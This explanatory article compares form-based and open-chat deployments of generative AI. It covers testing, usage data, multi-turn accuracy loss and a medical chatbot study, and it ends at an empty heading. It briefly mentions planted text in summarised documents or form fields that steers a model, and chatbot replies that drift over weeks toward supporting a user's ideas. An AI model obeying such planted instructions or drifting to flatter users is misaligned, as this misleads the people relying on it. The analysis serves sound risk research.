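# Structured and unstructured human interaction with generative AI: how the form of use changes deployment risk

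## What makes an interaction with a generative model structured or unstructured

A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, images, audio or code. Most that people use in daily life are large language models (LLMs), which work mainly with text, and companies build very different products on the same LLM. In a structured interaction, such as filling in a web form with a model behind it, the product's designer fixes in advance most of what a person can enter, the order of the steps and the form of the output. In an unstructured interaction, such as a conversation in an open chat window, the subject, order and length develop as the person and the model exchange messages.

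Suppose a pharmacy chain uses one model in two places. On the refill page, a patient picks a medicine from a list of current prescriptions, confirms the dose and chooses a branch, and the model turns the request into a short note for the pharmacist. On the health page, the patient can type a question about anything into an empty text box.

The refill page can fail by putting the wrong dose in the note, or by giving the patient no place to mention a new medicine that reacts badly with the old one. Its notes may also be right so often that the pharmacist stops reading them. A fault in the form tends to affect every patient who takes the same path. On the health page, a patient may leave out the symptom that matters, get a confident wrong answer and act on it without anyone else checking it. Another patient may return to the same conversation every night for weeks, and the model's answers may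 gradually come to support ideas they would have contradicted at the start.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same text can lead to different replies.

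This procedure does not check whether the likely continuation is true. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a volume on generative AI, the US standards institute NIST uses "confabulation" to mean false content that a model presents confidently, and treats it as a natural result of the design. NIST considers the problem especially relevant where people give open-ended prompts and want long replies, and in fields that demand expertise. Yet in its healthcare example, a summary of patient reports leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, even though summarizing is one of the most structured uses of a model.

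A model's context is everything it reads before it replies. A turn is one message and its reply, and an exchange with several turns is multi-turn. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so in a typical chat product the software resends the earlier messages and replies with each new message. A mistake in the second reply is therefore part of what the model reads before writing the third. Products that advertise a memory feature save notes about the user and insert them into later contexts.

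The operator of a product usually adds a system prompt, a text at the top of the context that sets the model's role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The user normally does not see it. A system prompt can make replies more or less likely, but it does not make any reply impossible. Designers can add structure through instructions or code, but only code guarantees that a limit holds. For example, if a system prompt limits a chat to refills, a patient can still type a question about chest pain and the model can still answer it, whereas a menu of four medicines does not let the patient select a fifth.

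Deploying a model means putting it to use for particular people in a particular setting. A deployment therefore includes the model, the system prompt, the interface, the data and tools that the operator connects, and the staff who handle the output. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that both depend on the context of the application, so a study of the model alone can identify hazards but cannot determine how large the risk is. The paper tested open-source guardrails, which filter what goes into a model and what comes out, on material that people had written to provoke bad behaviour in financial settings. The general-purpose guardrails missed most of the risks specific to the industry.

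### Six dimensions of structure

Structure is a matter of degree, and a deployment can be more structured in some respects than in others. The table compares six familiar kinds of product on the dimensions that most affect risk. The entries describe typical versions, and individual products differ.

| Product | What the person enters | Who chooses the next step | Form of the output | Length and memory | Purpose | Who sees the output before it has effect |
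|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Menu choices, or a phrase that software matches to one | The script | Prewritten text | A few steps, nothing kept | One task | Staff, who approved each reply in advance |
| One-click summary | A click, though the source text can be anything | The software | A short text of set length | One step, nothing kept | One task | The reader, often without the original |
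| Writing or coding assistant | Free text, with a draft or file | Mostly the person | Text or code that fits the draft | Minutes to hours, the file remains | One kind of work | The person, before accepting it |
| Open chat | Anything | The person and the model together | Anything the model can produce | Any length, often with memory | None set | The user alone |
| Companion app | Anything | The person and the model together | Talk in a fixed character | Months, with memory at the centre | Company | The user alone |
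| Agent | A goal in free text | The model | Actions as well as text | Many steps, with notes and files | Whatever the goal is | Sometimes nobody |

Whether an interaction is structured depends on everything that enters the model's context, including text the person didn't type. A person who uses the summary button types nothing, but the document being summarized can contain any text, including a sentence that somebody planted to steer the model.

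Restricting a model to a fixed set of outputs limits how severe its errors can be. If the pharmacy's software accepts only "approve", "refer to the pharmacist" and "reject", the worst result of even the strangest request is a wrong approval. That may be serious, but the designer can anticipate it and plan for it. A free-text reply could contain a wrong dose, a diagnosis or encouragement to stop treatment, and no one can list every possible harmful reply in advance.

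People can also agree on what counts as an error when an interaction has a fixed purpose. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that allows a model to give specialised advice, including financial advice, as long as it adds a disclaimer. That may be enough for a general assistant, but a broker has to follow rules about which recommendations suit which client, and the same advice about shares could break those rules even with a disclaimer.

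An undefined purpose can also leave an organisation unsure of what it has deployed. In January 2024 Argonne National Laboratory, a US research centre with several thousand employees, gave its staff a chatbot called Argo, which ran on a private copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Staff could use it in a browser or connect their own programs to the model through an application programming interface (API). Wagman, Dearing and Chetty report in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) that the lab had no specific purpose in mind for Argo beyond secure assistance at work. To protect sensitive data, the system did not store questions or replies. The researchers could therefore count users and tokens, but they had to rely on a survey of 66 employees and interviews with 22 of them to learn what people did with generative AI.

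An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the last column of the table matters. Suppose the model writes a wrong dose in one out of 1,000 refill notes, and the chain handles 100,000 refills a month. That makes 100 wrong notes a month. If pharmacists catch nine in ten, 10 get through. If their attention slips and they catch only half, 50 get through, even though the model hasn't changed. Automation bias, meaning excessive deference to the output of an automated system, lowers this catch rate.

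The volume of AI output can have the same effect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied its own workforce in 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Few workplaces use agents so heavily. Still, a workplace can have a human reviewer on its organisation chart who does not have enough time to do the review.

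### Workflows and agents

When a task takes several steps, a workflow uses code written in advance to determine when to call the model and what to do with its output. In an agent, the model chooses the next steps and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a database.

For the refill, a workflow might look up the prescription, call the model once to write the note, check that the note names a medicine on the patient's list, and place it in the pharmacist's queue. Anyone who can read the code can see the order of these steps before the workflow runs. An agent would instead receive a goal, such as renewing the patient's medicine, and access to the records, the clinic's email and the ordering system. It might start by checking the record or writing to the doctor, or it might find that the medicine is out of stock and order a substitute. Nobody knows which steps the agent will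 take until it takes them, and a reviewer has to reconstruct the sequence from the log.

The difference depends on who picks the steps, regardless of what the user sees. If a single button starts an agent, the person's side of the interaction is highly structured but the rest is not. Code can also restrict an agent with a list of permitted tools, a spending limit, or a rule that a person must approve each email before it is sent. An agent under all of those limits may be easier to predict than an open chat, and it can certainly do less damage than the same agent without them.

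The vocabulary is not settled. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts conversational tools, where a user asks and the model responds, with agentic tools, which take over multi-step tasks, inspect files and execute commands. Wagman and colleagues divide the uses at Argonne into "copilot" and "workflow agent". Their "workflow agent" is a system that does complex tasks mostly on its own, so the term describes an agent despite the word "workflow".

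### The size of the input space

A refill form with five steps and four options at each step has 4^5 = 1,024 paths. A tester who spends one minute on each path can check them all in about 17 hours, and a test script takes far less time.

Suppose a text box replaced the form and took messages of exactly twenty words, and patients had a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, much smaller than a real one. Each of the twenty positions would have 1,000 possibilities, giving 1,000^20 = 10^60 possible messages. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need 10^51 seconds to try them all, far longer than the age of the universe, which is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

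Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^30 were something a patient might plausibly write, 10^30 would remain. A tester does not need to try them all, because similar messages mostly get similar replies. Otherwise, nobody could test a chat product at all. But the tester still sees only a sample, which depends on someone's guess about what patients will write. The sample also has to cover conversations. A second message of the same length raises the count to 10^120, before allowing for the different replies the model might have given in between.

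The figure of 1,024 counts only what the person can choose. The model's replies also involve chance, so running each path once does not settle how it behaves. If a path produces a bad note once in 1,000 runs, 100 test runs will miss the fault about nine times in ten, since 0.999^100 is roughly 0.90. Where the software also puts the patient's record into the context, the variety of records multiplies the paths again. A form still gives its designer a complete list of the choices, and the designer can test each one as often as the budget allows.

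Adding one free-text box makes it impractical to list every possible submission. If the refill form ends with an optional field, "Anything else we should know?", of up to twenty words, twenty-word comments alone bring the number of possible submissions to 1,024 × 10^60, or about 10^63. The menus above the box don't restrict what a patient writes in it. She can mention that she has doubled her dose, ask whether she may drink alcohol, or paste in an instruction for the model to mark the request as urgent.

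How much the comment matters depends on where it goes. If the software passes it directly to the pharmacist and the model never reads it, the model still handles only the 1,024 paths. If the model reads the comment but can return only one of three codes, patients can enter anything, but there are still only three possible outputs. If the model reads the comment and writes an answer to the patient, the form now includes a chat, and its operator has taken on the risks of a chat, probably without having tested for them.

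The same multiplication applies to an agent's actions. An agent that chooses one of six tools at each of ten steps can follow 6^10 different sequences, about 60 million, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

### Standards and neighbouring terms

The distinction between structured and unstructured interaction sorts deployments by how much the designer has fixed. It is an analytical distinction, not a legal category. NIST's volume on generative AI lists twelve risks, which it labels by outcome, object or source and does not divide by form of use. The risk closest to this distinction is "human-AI configuration", which covers arrangements or interactions that can lead a person to treat an AI system as human, rely on it too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it. That includes both a pharmacist who approves notes unread and a lonely user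 of a companion app. These two cases have little in common for someone deciding what to test, largely because the form of the interaction is different.

Researchers who measure use classify it in other ways. Gehrmann and colleagues discuss open-ended conversational systems as a separate setting for risk. Anthropic sorts conversations into automation, where a person hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the person learns, checks work or improves something over several rounds. Neither distinction exactly matches the one between structured and unstructured interaction. A user who types "translate this document" into an open chat falls under automation in Anthropic's scheme, even though the chat would have accepted any other request. Usage statistics are therefore fairly rough proxies for structure.

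### How use divides between chat and software

Open chat is very widely used. ChatGPT has more than one billion users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI post of August 6. People using it for work were more than twice as likely as others to have it complete a task or create content, while people using it outside work mostly asked for information and explanations.

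Private use makes up a growing share of consumer ChatGPT requests. In OpenAI's data, work requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21%, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Coding help accounts for only 4.6%. Consumer use has thus shifted from drafts, which users can read before sending, towards advice, which they may follow without checking.

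People use the same chat window for different purposes on different days of the week. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Use shifted at weekends from business correspondence and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A general assistant therefore handles health conversations some of the time, whether or not its operator planned for them.

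Software that calls a model through an API uses it differently than people do in chat. In the January edition of the index, which covers November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations in its chat product as augmentation and 45% as automation, while automation dominated the API traffic. Office and administrative tasks, such as email management and document processing, had grown to 13% of API records. In the March edition, which covers one week of February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic but only 19% of chat conversations. This fits the idea that people build software for a narrow purpose and use chat for everything else. Sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months.

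PPC Land noted that augmentation in the chat product rose slightly to 53% in February, while the automated share of API traffic fell sharply. It attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, so the drop is weak evidence that people had begun to supervise the software more closely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had by then grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a piece of work into many small calls that the index labels as distinct tasks. API traffic is a poor proxy for structured use because it includes both fixed workflows and free-running agents. Anthropic also reports shares within chat and within the API separately, so the figures do not show the relative size of the two.

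Agents are the fastest-growing form of use. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI first built Codex for software developers, but growth was steepest outside that group. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

The June index also compares similar work in different products. Anthropic rated how much each conversation left to the model's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and in Cowork, a related product for general work. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code users also tend to choose stronger models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that ran on the mid-range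 model Sonnet, so the product probably matters more than the model. These are observational data, and people who prefer to delegate may pick the tool that suits them. Still, in chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

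## Why models do worse when a task arrives over several messages

A person who submits a form gives the model the whole task at once. In an open chat, people often begin with a rough request and add details as they read the replies. Models do much worse when a task arrives in pieces like this, even when the messages together contain the same instructions.

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental method, in which researchers give models the same tasks in one message and over several, and compare the scores. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. A revised version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

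### The sharded simulation

The method needs tasks with a known answer. One is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split each task into pieces, which they call shards. The first shard always states the overall goal, which here is to find how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The other four add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A language model proposed the shards, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. To check that no information was lost, they tested the shards as a list in a single message and dropped any task where the list scored below 80% of the score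 for the original wording.

A language model acting as a simulated user then talks to the model under test. The simulated user has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation. For example, it can answer a question about how fast Jay works with his hourly rate. Software sorts each of the tested model's replies into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer, and scores every attempt. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the shards run out.

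The conversation gets the score of its best attempt. This favours the conversational setting, since a model can try the snowball problem five times there but only once when it gets the whole problem in one message. The researchers also read several hundred conversations and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

In Jay's case, the difficulty comes with the last shard. The first four messages give the rate and the target, and dividing 60 by 20 gives a plausible answer of three hours. The fifth message makes that answer wrong, so the model has to replace it.

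The experiment has five conditions. The one called SNOWBALL has nothing to do with Jay.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | The baseline |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a list in one message | The effect of rewording, with nothing spread out |
| SHARDED | At most one new shard per turn | The effect of spreading the task over a conversation |
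| RECAP | SHARDED, then a last message that restates every shard | Whether one complete reminder repairs the damage |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per turn, plus all the earlier ones again | Whether constant reminders prevent the damage |

### How much models lose

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight developers on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to other software ("Actions"), solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. They ran each model ten times on every instruction in each of the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED conditions, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

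Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. The average score fell from about 90% to 65%. The rewording explains very little of this drop, because models given the same pieces in a single message still scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction.

The loss appears in the paper as 25 points, 39% and 35%. The 25 points are the difference between 90 and 65. The 39% is the share of the FULL score that is lost, averaged over tasks and models. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries. The loss on queries is more than three times as large in points, but both scores fell by about half. The 35% appears without a derivation in a figure caption of the 2025 version, and the conference version has 39% in the same place. Measured against CONCAT instead of FULL, the loss in the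 published scores is about 36%, which may be where the 35% came from.

Newer models still do worse when a task arrives over several messages. Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026) reports a 33% loss, down from 39%. The headline includes "up to", but the comparison with 39% suggests that 33% is an average. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The progress may be smaller than it looks, because the rerun compares SHARDED with CONCAT, and the older models lost about 36% on that comparison.

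In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested five models on the same six tasks, giving the instruction either all at once (FULL) or in pieces over several messages (SHARDED). On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower in SHARDED than in FULL, Grok 4.5 16.4 lower, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Grok had the best FULL score but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on complete instructions is a poor guide to how much it loses when they are split. All five models lost a lot on Actions and database queries. Losses on captions were moderate and similar across models, losses on code and maths varied more between models, and losses on summaries were the smallest.

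Much of the difference between Luna's 13.7-point loss and the 25-point loss reported in 2025 comes from the set-up, so the two figures don't show that the problem has halved. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, lost an average of 28 points over the six tasks in the older one and 19 in the newer one. Within a single set-up, Luna loses about 6 points less than GPT-4o. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend on four of the tasks, with GPT-5.2 losing 43 points and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini losing 33.

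### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become unable to solve some problems, or that it now solves them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction N times, collected the scores S, and calculated three quantities:

average P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

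Aptitude is roughly a model's score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Suppose two models both average 60 on ten problems. The first always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each problem in six runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Testing each problem once would show which four the first model can't solve, but it would reveal very little about the second model.

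Models do worse when an instruction is split over several messages (SHARDED) mainly because their results become erratic. Compared with giving the whole instruction at once (FULL), aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 in a good run, but from 70 to 20 in a bad run. Stronger models were more consistent than weaker ones in FULL, but this advantage almost disappeared in SHARDED, where good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

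Reducing a model's randomness doesn't help much when a task arrives over several messages. Temperature is the setting that controls how far a model strays from the likeliest next token, and at zero it should almost always pick that token. With the full instruction, a temperature of zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Models are not perfectly deterministic at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

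The pattern also holds for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's context. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, turned 750 questions that need several facts into conversations, and ran 1.5 million simulations with ten models and seven retrieval methods, plus a baseline without retrieval. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Some of the loss came from the search, because conversational wording led some retrieval methods to find worse passages. But even when the system had found every passage it needed in both conditions, the answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

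### Early guesses

Models tend to answer before they have all the information they need. On four of the six tasks, they mostly attempted a full answer in the first turn. Laban and colleagues could compare early and late attempts only on code and maths, where the timing varied enough. On those tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth.

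A model that answers at that point has to make up whatever is missing, and the invented details stay in the context alongside the real ones. When the user adds a fact, the model often patches its old answer when it should start again. Attempts grew longer as the conversations went on, and even the Python functions that ended up correct were 27% longer than those written from the full instruction. Long replies seem to make performance worse, probably because they contain more assumptions. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50% higher than the runs with the longest. The two reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem at length before replying, wrote replies a third longer than the other models did, which may be why they performed no better.

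Models also make less use of information from the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, each turn added new documents. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest documents, compared with 8% each for those from the second and third turns.

The comparison of early and late attempts shows only a correlation, because no one controlled when the models answered. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) came closer to a causal test by training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to hold back or ask for missing information until it had everything. Its score on maths problems split across several messages rose from 44.7 to 55.6, while the same model scored 71.5 with all the pieces in one list. Premature answers therefore seem to account for a good part of the loss in this model, but less than half.

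Splitting a task over two messages is enough to make models less reliable. Cutting instructions into two shards raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49, and finer cuts added comparatively little. These instructions were more complex than average, so the effect may be smaller for simpler ones. The effect also depends on whether a new message changes the whole answer. When Laban and colleagues had models translate a document two sentences at a time, scores did not fall, since each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact. A long chat made up of separate small requests should be fairly safe from this failure.

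### Editing the model's own replies

If a model's earlier answers mislead it, removing them should help. Li and colleagues took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last answer again.

The edit raised the average score by 2.7 points across 2,973 conversations, a small gain compared with the five models' average loss of 18.6 points. The effects varied widely. Scores on Actions rose by 22.3 points, but scores on code fell by 13.3, perhaps because having a half-finished program in the context is useful. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 14.9 points. Among tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Filler as long as the original replies had nearly the same effect as the single word, so the length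 of the history was not the reason.

A finer version of the experiment, called Turn Surgery, tests the effect of individual replies. The researchers picked 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the full instruction at once. For each reply before the last, they blanked only that reply and let the model regenerate everything after it. At least one of these edits improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. Where the answer could only be right or wrong, a single edit turned a failure into a success in 48.4% of cases.

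On average, however, blanking a reply made no difference at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation. It improved the result at 31.5% and worsened it at 10.8%. The harmful replies didn't cluster near the end, so a simple rule such as deleting the latest reply would not catch them.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong, and a second try at a failed problem sometimes succeeds by luck. Each conversation also had about six replies to edit, which gave several chances for a lucky success. To account for this, the researchers ran a control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, regenerating the same stretch with the original reply left in place. Blanking a reply still beat the control by 8.5 points on average, compared with 14.8 points over the original result in the full set. The model's own replies therefore cause some of the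 failures, but the researchers could identify the harmful ones only after the fact.

### From simulated users to real ones

The simulated user is passive. It supplies the next detail and hardly ever remarks that the last answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues think that this explains much of the effect. They split the production of a reply into working out what the person wants and then doing it:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

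The sum runs over everything the person might mean. Liu and colleagues argue that models remain good at carrying out a clear intent but fail at inferring it. For example, if a model answers that Jay needs three hours and the user replies only that some snowballs melt, the model may treat the user as accepting its approach and adding a remark. The reply "no, you forgot the melting" would be harder to misread. Liu and colleagues also defend early guessing as reasonable, since developers train models to be helpful to a typical user, who would dislike constant clarifying questions.

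This plausibly explains why the model sticks to its guess. They also claim that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem because the user has left out necessary information, but this does not fit the benchmark. By the last turn the conversation contains every shard, and the CONCAT results show that models can solve the task from those same shards. The model instead lacks a correct view of which statements still hold.

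Laban and colleagues expect the loss with real users to be larger than in the simulation. Real people change their minds, misunderstand terms, give up and leave things out. In an experiment the paper cites, people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. But real users can also object to a wrong answer, and many of their chats are not a single task split into pieces. The simulation found a weakness in every model tested, under conditions that mostly favored the model, but it does not measure how often any actual product fails.

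### Reminders, rewriting and retraining

The simplest remedy is to add a line to the system prompt. Telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once, and that it could ask questions, raised its average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 60.2. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of making a model wait without retraining it, including having a second model control when the first could answer, and found marginal or negative effects.

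Repeating the user's information works better. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with RECAP and 65.3 with SNOWBALL. In both conditions the last message contains everything that CONCAT contains, yet GPT-4o scored 90.9 with CONCAT, so the earlier conversation must still be lowering the score. RECAP is also hard to use in practice because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last. In the RAG study, Handa and Azad found that such reminders could restore the full score, but only with retrieval methods that first use a model to extract names or keywords from the question.

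Liu and colleagues added a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation and writes one complete request, which is all the assistant sees and answers. Another model derived the mediator's rules from five examples per task. These rules include taking facts from the user's messages and ignoring the AI's replies. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5 to 72.6. With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator added about 20 points, while a memory system that stored the user's facts added about 3.

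Retraining has worked best so far. Chen and colleagues first teach a model to wait, then use it as its own teacher. One copy reads all the shards in a list, the other reads them as a conversation, and training pushes the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer towards those of the first. Across five open models, this closed 75 to 100% of the gap on maths problems and shortened most models' conversations. With a little extra training, the benefit carried over to database queries and Actions. The models evidently already had the ability but had not learned to use it in conversation. They were small, though, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest got worse at handling the list. The simulated user was again cooperative, except in a brief test with one model, where accuracy held up even though the user gave false values and corrected them later.

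| Remedy | Model | In shards | With the remedy | In one message | Share of loss recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOWBALL | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% | Laban and colleagues |
| RECAP | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 52% | Laban and colleagues |
| Mediator | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% | Liu and colleagues |
| Retraining | Phi-4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 75% | Chen and colleagues |
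| Retraining | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 100% | Chen and colleagues |

The first three rows show averages over the same four tasks, while the retraining rows cover maths only and use the CONCAT score as the one-message score. For GPT-5.2, 91.1 is the mean of the four task scores, although the paper reports 92.7.

### Collecting the details first

A form that collects every detail before calling the model avoids this failure. On the pharmacy's refill page, the model receives the request only after the patient has chosen the medicine, dose and branch, so it doesn't have to guess from an incomplete request or work from its own earlier guesses.

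When the software calls the model matters more than how the page looks. A chat window can ask one question at a time, store the answers in ordinary code and call the model once at the end, which amounts to CONCAT. A form that sends each field to the model as the patient completes it, and keeps the replies in the context, recreates SHARDED.

Some products need a real conversation because people often start a chat without knowing exactly what they want. The experiments suggest letting them talk it through, then having the software write out the complete request, show it to the person for correction, and send it to the model in a fresh context. The person's check matters because the rewriting can introduce new mistakes. Laban and colleagues recommend that anyone whose chat has gone wrong do this manually, by asking the model to gather everything said so far and taking the result to a new conversation.

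Collecting the details first helps only with details the person provides. If the patient never mentions a new medicine, the model will work reliably, but from an incomplete request.

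## What people leave out and misread when they consult a chatbot

In the sharded simulation, the model eventually received every detail. A real patient who doesn't know that a symptom matters has little reason to mention it, and she also has to work out which part of the reply to act on.

Most of the research on this problem concerns health, also a common use of open chat. In January 2026 OpenAI said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked a health question each week, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. In the central experiment, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to assess medical cases with or without a chatbot (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*).

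### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they all agreed on the right course of action. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

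One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. It also covers his engineering degree and medical history. Every scenario included irrelevant details like these, so participants had to decide what was worth passing on.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, and every group produced 600 responses. In each response, the participant chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' lists.

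When the models received the full scenario and the same questions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. This puts the control group's success rate below about 48%, so most people in both groups failed to name a relevant condition.

The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43.0% of the time, against 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Given the full scenario, the models were right only 56.3% of the time, so even people who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly. The scoring was strict, since choosing the emergency department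 when the doctors had chosen an ambulance counted as an error.

### Where the information gets lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much went missing before the model replied and how much afterwards.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
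| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate of identifying relevant conditions falls by about 26 points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the final answer. The larger drop therefore comes after the model has named a relevant condition. The middle row somewhat overstates the models' performance, though, because it counts conditions that a reply mentions only in passing.

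The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. In a conversation about gallstones, the user didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the right diagnosis. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 70%.

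Missing symptoms probably don't account for all 26 points. The researchers asked for every relevant condition when they tested the models alone, but participants could ask whatever they liked. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and a model answering such a question may never mention other possible causes.

The model made some of the mistakes itself. In two conversations it gave a correct answer first and then added wrong ones as the user supplied details, much as models do when they get a task in pieces. In two others it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation it gave a participant in the UK part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

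The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have worked almost as well, so people evidently had trouble telling the good suggestions from the bad ones. Two participants seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". But another participant held back some information and used it to check the model's suggestions, and one with a scenario about kidney stone pain noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it back to the right answer.

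A model's score when tested alone on the full scenario didn't predict how useful it was in conversation. Command R+ scored lowest alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Even so, its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support choosing a chatbot by the score it gets alone.

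### Two accounts of the same headache

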